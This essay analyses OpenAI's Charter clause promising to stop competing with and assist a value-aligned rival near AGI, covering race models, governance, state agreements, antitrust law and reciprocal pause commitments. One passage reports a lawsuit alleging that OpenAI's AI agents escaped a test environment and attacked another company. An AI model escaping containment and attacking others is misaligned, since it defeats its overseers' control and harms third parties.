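"Start assisting" could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over the whole company. In 2019 OpenAI described itself as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors received reduced payouts or none. That statement is more specific about the form of help and what it could cost investors, but it is a weaker promise, because OpenAI wrote "willing" instead of "commit" and left out the Charter's trigger. Tech Brew describes the Charter's clause as requiring OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival. OpenAI's managers might keep some influence in a merged company but would have none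 after a donation. The kind of help also matters for safety, because engineers who help test the leader's models give it more time for precautions, while engineers who help it build faster may bring AGI closer.

Any agreement also needs the other project's consent. The leader may not want a competitor's staff near its most valuable models, or may hold out for better terms. The Charter does not specify whether OpenAI has to stop competing during negotiations. If OpenAI has to stop, the leader can take its time, to OpenAI's disadvantage. Otherwise, OpenAI can keep racing until the talks end, and it has some control over when that happens.

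### Hard cases

Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 55 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 60 per cent. The rival passes the typical trigger. If the two chances are independent, there is a 33 per cent chance that both companies succeed, a 22 per cent chance that only the rival does and a 27 per cent chance that only OpenAI does. If each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the rival has a 38.5 per cent chance of finishing first and OpenAI has a 43.5 per cent chance. If the clause is read as requiring the rival to be ahead, OpenAI may therefore continue, and the clause does not prevent the late-stage race that OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI can also avoid the clause by being optimistic about its own chances. If it lowered its own estimate to 50 per cent and changed nothing else, the rival would be ahead and OpenAI would have to stop.

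Now suppose there are four rivals, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. In practice that total would be lower, because companies that use similar methods tend to fail together. OpenAI would be likely to lose to one of them, but no single project passes 50 per cent, so the typical trigger does not apply. Each additional competitor makes a race harder to slow and any one project less likely to pass the threshold. OpenAI could combine the chances, but it would then have to pick one project to assist, and the other three would go on racing.

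If two companies adopt the same clause, each could decide that the other is ahead, and both would stop to help. They could easily correct that mistake by talking to each other. But each company is more likely to overrate itself, in which case neither would stop. The arrangement works only if both accept the same estimate of who is ahead, which probably requires a third party that can inspect both companies' work. The clause also gives each company a reason to exaggerate its progress, since the one that looks closest to AGI receives the other's help.

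The clause does not apply if OpenAI distrusts the leading project. In a message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, for example, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that OpenAI's goal was to avoid one. If DeepMind came close to AGI first, people who still felt that way would see no duty to help it, and might think they had a duty to beat it. The Charter contains no fallback for this situation, such as an offer to slow down if the other side does. It still commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, which points towards racing harder.

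### The argument that the trigger already held

In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI had met its own condition for stepping aside and should stop competing. *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, daily.dev's summary of the essay, gives two premises. Altman's forecasts for AGI had shortened to roughly two years, which is the period in the clause's typical trigger, and leaderboards ranked OpenAI's GPT models behind those of Anthropic and Google. The essay was partly a complaint about the gap between OpenAI's founding ideals and its economic incentives, but its argument is still worth testing.

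Altman's timeline does not by itself show that the trigger has been met, because a forecast of when AGI will arrive covers every project, including OpenAI's own, while the trigger concerns a single rival. If Altman thinks there is an even chance that anybody will build AGI within two years, no single project can have a better-than-even chance. He would have to be much more confident for a rival to pass the typical trigger. If three equally strong companies have independent chances, a 90 per cent chance that at least one succeeds gives each about 54 per cent. Both rivals would then pass the typical trigger, but neither would be ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI's plan to have automated AI researchers by March 2028 does not show that the trigger has been met either, because it concerns OpenAI's own progress in one line of work.

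The leaderboards cited to show that rivals were ahead are decent evidence that a company is competitive, but they don't establish who is closest to AGI. They compare how well models do on particular tests or how much users like their answers. AGI in the Charter's sense requires autonomous work across most of the economy, and a model can win a ranking by a few points without being noticeably nearer to that. Most rankings also leave out models that companies have not released to the public, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To say who was closest, OpenAI would need to know about its rivals' computing power, unreleased models and rate of improvement.

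The conclusion also assumes that Anthropic or Google is value-aligned and safety-conscious, which the summary does not state. Anthropic has the better claim. Its chief executive wrote most of the Charter, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that Anthropic does not share its values. OpenAI's board also approached him about a merger in November 2023, as Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. Google's claim is less certain because it owns DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders expressed fears about DeepMind's Hassabis.

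Farrow and Marantz suggest an earlier date. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", and in a passage that thezvi quotes, they describe this as arguably the moment when, under the Charter, OpenAI might have stopped competing and started working with other companies. But Altman was writing about the progress of AI as a whole, and his post gave no reason to think that a rival was closer to AGI than OpenAI.

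So neither argument shows that the trigger was met. Outsiders couldn't show that it wasn't met either, because they would need OpenAI's private forecasts for itself and its rivals.

### What the clause would change if rivals believed it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. It predates the Charter by more than four years, but it can help us work out what an assist clause would do if it were believed.

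In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, capability matters more than skimping on safety.

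In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and cutting safety makes that win more dangerous, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which is the safety level each team chooses. If that figure is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. Less enmity and fewer teams therefore both make the race safer. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five.

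Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
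| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The last column fits the assist clause best, because OpenAI must be able to compare itself with its rivals to know whether to stop. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ* and chooses a safety level of *s*. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only when *se* is greater than *Δ*, so the leader can raise its safety as far as *Δ*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

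The leader can thus be more careful the less the team behind it minds losing. With a lead of 0.3 and a follower whose enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the follower's enmity is 0.5, the leader doubles its safety to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, it takes every precaution. OpenAI promised to regard its mission as fulfilled if it helped others build safe AGI, which would make its enmity towards a trusted leader low. If the leader believed this, it could slow down long before OpenAI had to stop competing or start helping, so the clause could slow the race without ever being triggered. But the leader would also have to know that OpenAI considered it value-aligned. OpenAI could partly reassure it in advance by naming the projects that qualify, or at least publishing the criteria.

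If OpenAI stopped, the race would have one team fewer. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 and an enmity of 1. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the second team drops out, the lead grows to 0.7 and the risk of disaster falls from 80 to 30 per cent. The model has no term for assistance, but if the second team's help added 0.3 to the leader's capability, the lead would reach 1.0 and the leader could take every precaution. One company's promise achieves little, however, when another company that has promised nothing is close behind. If the third team had started at 0.75, the second team's withdrawal would have widened the lead only from 0.2 to 0.25.

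Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which is what OpenAI said in 2019 it was willing to do. But they found that extra teams can make the race slightly safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a reckless team with little skill is less likely to win. At *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

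The table also shows that checking the trigger can raise the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent when everyone learns everyone's capability, because close rivals now know that they are close. If believable promises halved the enmity of both teams, the risk would fall to 42 per cent, below the original 50. These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the teams choose once, that their capabilities never change, and that each dislikes losing to every rival equally, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only to rivals it trusts. The model is therefore a better guide to whether the clause raises or lowers the risk than to the size of the change.

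### A promise only a laggard has to keep

An obvious objection is that the clause binds only a company that admits it is behind. Admitting this could drive away investors, customers and staff, so a company that is losing may be tempted not to. Scott Alexander described this kind of temptation in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his response to the 2023 statement in which OpenAI restated the clause. He imagined an oil company that promises to behave well once climate change becomes a crisis. Even if the company is sincere, its profits may lead it to keep waiting for final proof and never stop pumping oil. *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* nevertheless lists the clause among the parts of OpenAI's statement that Alexander praised.

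A defender of the clause can reply that the promise can matter even if a company never publicly admits it is behind. Its managers, board and senior researchers see internal forecasts, and a written trigger gives any of them grounds to demand a decision. Amodei used the clause this way in 2019, when he made keeping it a condition in an argument with his own chief executive. The promise also makes it less painful to admit defeat, since the losing company would have a part in the winner's work instead of failing. And it is much harder for a company to keep denying that it is behind once the gap reaches a year.

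In Armstrong's model, however, the clause is least useful when the lead is large. Once *Δ* is at least as large as *e*, the leader takes every precaution whether or not the follower has promised anything. The clause would reduce the danger most in a close race, which is also where a company can most easily persuade itself that it is not behind. The best defense of the clause is that real followers may not give up as calmly as those in the model. If companies behave like the players in the experiment on falling behind, OpenAI might gamble on catching up even when it was clearly beaten. A promise to help the leader would give its board an alternative when the board could no longer deny that OpenAI was losing. For closer races, OpenAI could let an outside panel see its forecasts and decide when the trigger holds, but the Charter leaves that decision with OpenAI.

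## Whether anyone can make OpenAI keep the clause

If OpenAI's directors concluded that a rival had met the trigger, they would still need the power to act. OpenAI seems to have given away part of that power the year after it published the Charter.

In July 2019, four months after OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. According to Amodei's notes, the terms let Microsoft block any merger. If he read the contract correctly, OpenAI could no longer merge with a rival, the fullest form of help it could offer, without the consent of an investor that stood to lose from the merger. The reported veto covers only mergers, so OpenAI could still have stopped training new models or lent a rival some of its safety researchers.

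Neither company appears to have said whether the veto still exists. They revised their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. Even without a veto, OpenAI would have to persuade other shareholders, because Delaware law generally requires holders of a majority of the voting shares to approve a merger. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, had 26 per cent of the common shares after the reorganisation, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and other critics of the restructuring that includes a former OpenAI employee.

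Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's technology that would outlast a decision by OpenAI to stop competing. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, that Microsoft can use this technology until 2032, even if it amounts to AGI, and can sell it independently of OpenAI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until a verified AGI exists if that comes first. If OpenAI stopped training models to give the leading project more time, Microsoft, which never signed the Charter, could continue from where OpenAI left off.

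### The weekend OpenAI discussed joining a rival

OpenAI's board is known to have discussed joining a rival once. The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and talked to Anthropic about a merger that weekend. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, described the talks in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that Anthropic proposed to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was unhappy about the idea but remembered the other directors, especially Helen Toner, as more open to it. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach.

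Toner has publicly disputed his account of her role. Palazzolo reported that the board approached Amodei, so it is unclear from the public record who suggested the merger or who wanted it.

According to Sutskever, the talks ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The companies' investors may have been one. Amazon and Google had both agreed to invest heavily in Anthropic that autumn, and neither would have been keen to share the company with Microsoft. Microsoft could also have blocked the merger by itself if it still had its veto.

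OpenAI's staff were another obstacle. Within days, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Much of what OpenAI could give a rival is its engineers' knowledge, and a board can't make engineers work for a company they don't want to join.

No public account suggests that the directors thought they were applying the assist clause. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market at the time, and nobody was claiming that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The board had just dismissed its chief executive and needed someone to run the company. Still, the episode is the closest the clause has come to being tested, because the directors seriously considered handing OpenAI to a rival. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Any director who considers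 applying the clause will probably remember that.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let its for-profit arm run the business alone. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that gave money to causes such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and pressed OpenAI to change the plan. The for-profit arm instead became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose besides profit, and the nonprofit kept control of it. Each attorney general got a list of commitments in return for not objecting.

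Whitmer was surprised to see the Charter on both lists, because OpenAI had never publicly said that the new company would keep it. Paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, provides that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

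"Will use" is more naturally read as a promise about how OpenAI will behave, since the paragraph appears in a list that begins "It is therefore agreed". On a narrower reading, OpenAI promised only to publish the Charter, and the rest of the sentence describes what the Charter is. OpenAI would then comply by leaving the Charter on its website, but California had little reason to bargain for a page that was already online.

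But even on the broader reading, OpenAI promised to use the Charter's "principles", and the assist clause may not be one. It is a commitment ("we commit to") under the Charter's heading of long-term safety. A lawyer for the state could argue that OpenAI can't follow the principle of long-term safety while ignoring the one specific thing it committed to do. OpenAI could reply that it pursues long-term safety by other means.

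The memorandum also identifies the Charter by its web address, without attaching a copy. OpenAI could argue that the address refers to whatever text is on the page at the time, in which case it could remove the assist clause and continue to publish "the OpenAI Charter". California would presumably answer that it had agreed to the text that was there in October 2025.

Delaware described its version more strongly. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter among the commitments the state secured. The promise there is to use the principles, with no mention of publishing them. But this is a press release, and a court would look first at the formal statement behind it. A lawyer in the Delaware office told the press that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", which at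 least suggests the state thought it had obtained more than a promise to publish the document online.

The California memorandum also sets out which changes need the Foundation's written approval and which the Foundation must report to the state at least 21 days before consenting.

| Change | Foundation's written approval | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the company's mission** | Required | Required |
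| **Merging the company into a rival that takes control** | Required | Required |
| **Amending the company's governance guidelines** | Required | Not listed |
| **Moving a headquarters out of California** | Not listed | Required |
| **Rewriting or deleting the assist clause** | Not listed | Not listed |

The notice requirement covers some amendments to the "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the company's certificate of incorporation, not the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI would therefore face more formalities in keeping its promise by merging with a rival than in deleting the promise. But Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a deletion if the state treated the Charter as part of OpenAI's governance.

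### Other terms that could help

Two other parts of the memorandum may do more than paragraph 4 to make OpenAI keep the clause. Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The assist clause is meant to leave time for safety precautions, so whether to apply it is arguably a safety issue. If so, the directors could not refuse to apply it on the ground that it would cost investors too much. This rule is also in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it binds the directors directly.

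Whether the rule covers the assist clause depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets those words. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve the company's actions on such issues, and the memorandum confirms that the committee can halt the release of a model. The memorandum does not mention any power to stop OpenAI from training models or to order it to help a competitor.

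Under paragraph 13, the company must lend the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation wanted to help another project build AGI safely, it could try to use this power, for instance by asking for a team of safety researchers. But any access to research and intellectual property has to preserve the value of both, which seems to rule out giving OpenAI's best models to a rival.

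Most of the people who would use these powers sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second director to serve only the Foundation in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for appointing a second. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. A board with that view of itself would find it difficult to order the company to stop competing.

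The Foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the prospect of receiving more shares could lead the Foundation to favour speed over caution. That concern is stronger for the assist clause, because the Foundation would be giving up part of its own endowment to help a competitor.

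*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the corporate structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three companies settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. The Safety and Security Committee has delayed some of OpenAI's releases, which counts against that conclusion. But honouring the assist clause could cost OpenAI its whole business, far more than the sales it loses from a delay.

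Investors would find it hard to remove directors who applied the clause. Dismissing a director of the company takes the votes of two-thirds of the shares, and shareholders can dismiss no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its original 26 per cent against a dismissal, investors would need about 90 per cent of all the other shares. The Foundation's directors therefore have some freedom to keep the promise, though they may have less reason to do so. The percentage of shares they control will also shrink as the company issues new ones.

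### Who could sue

The summary on 80,000 Hours' page says the Charter, including the assist clause, "remains binding". Whitmer was more careful in the interview. He welcomed the reference to the Charter but wished some of the Charter had gone into the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain also describes OpenAI as recommitted to the clause, but explains that the clause would have to be in the certificate to legally bind the company, and it isn't. The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to whatever it promised them about the Charter, but the certificate gives the directors no separate duty to follow the clause.

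California has the clearest route to court. It is a party to the memorandum, OpenAI has accepted that the San Francisco Superior Court will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. If OpenAI deleted the clause or announced that it would never apply it, the state could argue that OpenAI had broken paragraph 4.

Proving that OpenAI should already have stopped competing would be much harder. The state would have to show that a particular rival was value-aligned and close to AGI, but OpenAI wrote the clause so that it decides both questions itself. A court would also hesitate over the remedy. It could order OpenAI to restore the Charter's text or make a decision it had avoided, but assisting a rival consists largely of work, and American courts do not usually order people to work for someone.

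California has shown it is prepared to sue OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a suit on 16 November over an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit names both the Foundation and the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The reported claims are public nuisance and a breach of the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, and do not rest on the Charter. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

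California accuses OpenAI of violating the ban on fraudulent practices by misleading the public about its safeguards. The state could in principle make a similar accusation about the assist clause if OpenAI left it on its website with no intention of honouring it. It would need evidence of what OpenAI's managers intended, such as internal messages, and some reason to think that the promise had misled anyone.

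Delaware's attorney general could sue on different grounds. Under state law she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She could argue that the Foundation's directors breached their duty to the mission by letting the company race when the mission required it to stop. She could use the Charter as evidence of what the mission requires, without having to show that it was a contract.

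Shareholders could bring a similar case on the company's behalf, but while OpenAI is private, only those holding at least 2 per cent of its shares can do so. A holding that size was worth about $10 billion at the time of the restructuring, when the Foundation's 26 per cent was worth about $130 billion. Whitmer explained that if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, a holding worth $2 million will be enough.

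A lower threshold would help only if some shareholder wanted to sue, and most would be asking a court to reduce the value of their own shares. An investor who also had a large stake in the leading rival might be willing, but other shareholders would say the suit served the rival's interests. In the interview, host Rob Wiblin doubted that judges could assess a company's safety decisions, and thought they would find it easier after something had gone wrong. Whitmer answered that Delaware's courts regularly deal with complicated business disputes. Both may be right, but the clause is meant to prevent a disaster, so a judgment after one would come too late.

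Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it money, tried another route. He sued, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the mission he was paying for, and lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI kept or broke its promises. It does suggest that anyone else with a claim should not wait. For the assist clause, it is uncertain when the time limit would start, since OpenAI has never openly refused to apply the clause.

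### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's new statement of principles, published in April 2026, did not include the assist clause. On that basis, Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. But the omission did not necessarily withdraw the clause. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, and the clause was still there when Not For Private Gain checked in September.

The two documents create a problem under the memorandum, which identifies the Charter as the source of the company's principles. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, beginning with democratisation, and linked to the April statement. If paragraph 4 requires OpenAI to use the Charter, the attorneys general could reasonably ask whether it still does. But if the paragraph requires only publication, OpenAI can follow any principles it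 likes as long as it keeps the Charter online.

OpenAI's leaders have also begun to describe competition differently. In September 2026, Altman warned of one person or company holding extreme power, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He wanted a "narrow middle path" on which no single laboratory or country accumulates too much power. In November, in the essay in which OpenAI proposed shared safety standards, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

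The assist clause is based on the opposite worry, that competition becomes dangerous in the late stages of AGI development, and it would have two leading companies work on one project. Someone who held Altman's newer view might refuse on principle to apply the clause, and could quote the Charter's own warning against concentrating power. Anyone at OpenAI who still believed in the clause could answer that OpenAI limited it to value-aligned projects because of that danger. Neither statement withdraws the clause, but together with its absence from the April principles, they are decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders no longer take it into account in their plans.

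OpenAI could clear this up in a paragraph. In November 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose any information about how it would carry out the clause. In September 2026 the coalition asked again, calling on OpenAI to confirm whether it was still committed and to describe what it had done to prepare. Preparation could be as simple as naming the people who estimate how close rivals are to AGI.

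The coalition wanted the answer in the annual public report on the company's progress towards its mission, which paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026. The first year ended in late October, and it is unclear whether a report has appeared since. A report could satisfy paragraph 17 without mentioning the clause, because OpenAI only has to demonstrate progress towards the mission. The California Attorney General could also raise the clause directly. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. Those meetings are private, so the public might never learn what OpenAI answered.

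### When helping a rival is illegal

An agreement between competitors to stop competing is often illegal, whatever their motives. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Antitrust law would not prevent OpenAI from deciding on its own to stop work on new models, because that decision involves no agreement. But the case-by-case agreements that the clause calls for do raise an antitrust problem.

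In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against two companies after one paid the other to stop competing. Both prepared students for the Georgia bar exam, and in 1980 they agreed that one would withdraw from the state in exchange for $100 per student and a share of the revenue above a certain price. The price of the course soon rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face, so the companies could not defend it by pointing to its benefits. If OpenAI agreed with Anthropic to stop training models in return for a share of Anthropic's profits, a court might see the same kind of bargain. An agreement without payment would look less like a scheme to raise prices, but it would still remove a competitor.

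A concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and judges could not make an exception whenever an industry thought competition was harmful. OpenAI's reason for the assist clause is very similar. It could argue that its case is different because AI could endanger everyone and a badly designed bridge could not, but the 1978 ruling gives a judge little room to accept this.

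A full merger may be legally safer than a bare agreement to stop competing. Under the Clayton Act, the authorities and the courts consider whether a merger is likely to reduce competition substantially, and the companies can present evidence of its benefits. A merger of two leading AI developers would struggle to pass that test. The law makes an exception for a company that is about to fail and has no other serious buyer, but OpenAI might not qualify, because it could be losing the race to AGI while its revenue was still growing fast. The companies would also have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days at first and much longer if officials wanted more information. A year's delay would use up half of the two-year period in the clause's typical trigger.

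Joint safety work is the easiest help to give because it carries the least legal risk. If OpenAI and a rival developed tests for dangerous behaviour together, or shared research on how to monitor AI agents, they could go on competing over everything else. Courts generally weigh the benefits of such projects against the harm. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees this treatment to joint research ventures and limits the damages faced by those registered with the government. The companies could still get into trouble if they used the meetings to agree on release dates or to limit how much computing power each would buy. Joint safety work by itself would also fulfil only OpenAI's promise to "start assisting" a rival, not its promise to "stop competing".

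Companies now have less official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice issued guidelines in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them. Companies can still ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. At the start of the Covid pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer urgent requests about public health within seven days, so they can move quickly if they want to. OpenAI could submit a draft assistance agreement long before any rival came close to AGI. Doing so would also give rivals some evidence that OpenAI meant to use one.

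European law is a little more flexible, at least as written. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued in *AI & Antitrust* (2021) that AI developers could reduce the tension with EU competition law by designing their cooperation carefully. The EU allows some agreements that restrict competition if they promote technical progress, share the benefits with consumers, impose only indispensable restrictions, and don't let the parties eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Shared safety research could meet these conditions, but an agreement under which one of two leading developers stops competing would probably fail the last one.

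Governments sometimes let security concerns influence competition policy. Cullen O'Keefe studied the American precedents in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020). In the 1950s, the Defense Department supported the telephone company AT&T when the Justice Department wanted to separate it from its manufacturing arm, and AT&T kept the arm in the 1956 settlement. An administration that wanted OpenAI to help another American laboratory could decide not to challenge the agreement. But private parties can also sue under American antitrust law, and the administration's decision would not bind a customer who faced higher prices.

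Amodei and Altman differ on how much of an obstacle the law is, mostly because they are discussing different measures. Amodei thinks some useful coordination needs government support, and he was discussing limits that several companies would observe together. Altman wrote in September 2026 that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting to earn the public's confidence, the Free Press Journal reported. His examples were independent auditors and written safety cases for large training runs, both of which OpenAI can adopt alone. The assist clause involves the kind of coordination Amodei was discussing as soon as OpenAI negotiates terms with the leader. Congress could remove the legal risk by exempting such agreements, but OpenAI could still choose not to sign one.

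## Promises to hold back if rivals do the same

The assist clause would require OpenAI to give up the race by itself. A reciprocal commitment is easier to make, because a company has to hold back only if named rivals, or enough of them, do too. But each company can wait for the others, so all of them can keep their promises without anybody slowing down.

### Three companies and a fourth

Suppose company A promises to pause its training of stronger models if at least one of its two rivals, B and C, pauses. C makes the same promise about A and B. B promises to pause only if both A and C do.

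All three companies keep their promises if none of them pauses, because no condition is met, or if all of them pause. Each of the other six outcomes breaks at least one promise. If any two companies pause, the third company's condition is met, so it must pause too. If only one pauses, at least one other must follow, because C must pause if A does, A must pause if C does, and both must pause if B does.

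Suppose C drops its condition and pauses. A then has to pause, and once A and C have both paused, B has to pause too, so the only outcome left is that all three pause. A or B could have started the same chain. If C trusts the other two, it loses very little by going first, because it is alone only until A responds. If C doesn't trust them, it faces the loss its condition was meant to prevent.

A fourth company, D, never pauses, whatever the others do. The table shows what happens if A, B and C all use the same wording and D is in the market.

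| A, B and C each promise to pause if... | Can the three still pause together? |
|---|---|
| **every other company pauses** | No |
| **at least two others pause** | Yes |
| **at least one other pauses** | Yes |
| **the other two, listed by name, pause** | Yes |
| **companies with 60% of its rivals' computing power pause** | Yes if all four are the same size, no if D is twice as big as each of the others |

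In the last row, two of the three rivals have 67 per cent of the rivals' computing power if all three are the same size, but only 50 per cent if D is twice as large as each of the others. When companies word their promises differently, some can pause while others race. For example, if A and C keep their original promises and B promises to pause "if every other company does", A and C can pause while B and D race.

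A promise that can take effect without D is not always better than one that requires everyone. B may have insisted on everyone because a pause that leaves out a strong competitor lets that competitor take the lead and does not reduce the danger. The other three can ignore D for a while if it is two years behind, but not if it is level with them. However, strict wording can keep a promise from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states, and it has never taken effect because several of them have not ratified it.

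### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract is one way to get from nobody holding back to everybody holding back. Each party signs a promise that takes effect only if enough others sign by a set date. On Kickstarter, for example, backers pay only if pledges reach the project's target.

In the earlier games, two companies get 4 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. Now suppose they can sign an enforceable contract to hold back, which takes effect only if both sign. If the rival signs, a company gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing, because its refusal cancels the deal and both race. If the rival refuses, the company gets 2 either way. Signing therefore never makes a company worse off, and it no longer needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back. This is true even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a company could get 5 by racing while its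 rival held back, because the rival now holds back only if both have signed.

A contract among four AI companies has to specify how many must sign before it takes effect. If all four must sign, none can race while the others hold back, but any one company can block the contract. If three are enough, no single company can block it, but any company that would like to race while the other three pause has a reason to let them sign, so all four may wait. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a partial remedy called a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a small sum to everyone who signed if the contract fails. A company that expects failure can then gain by signing, so "nobody signs" is no longer a stable outcome. A government could offer such a payment to AI companies, though it would have to be large to interest them.

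When both sides promise "I will if you will," the promises are circular and don't settle what either side does. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) avoids this problem by having each player submit a device that reads the other player's device and then chooses an action. For example, a device could hold back when it meets a copy of itself and race otherwise. The paper proves that, in two-player games, devices that respond to each other in this way can support any feasible outcome in which both players do at least as well as they could guarantee on their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a company can guarantee itself 2 by racing, so mutual restraint, which gives each company 4, qualifies.

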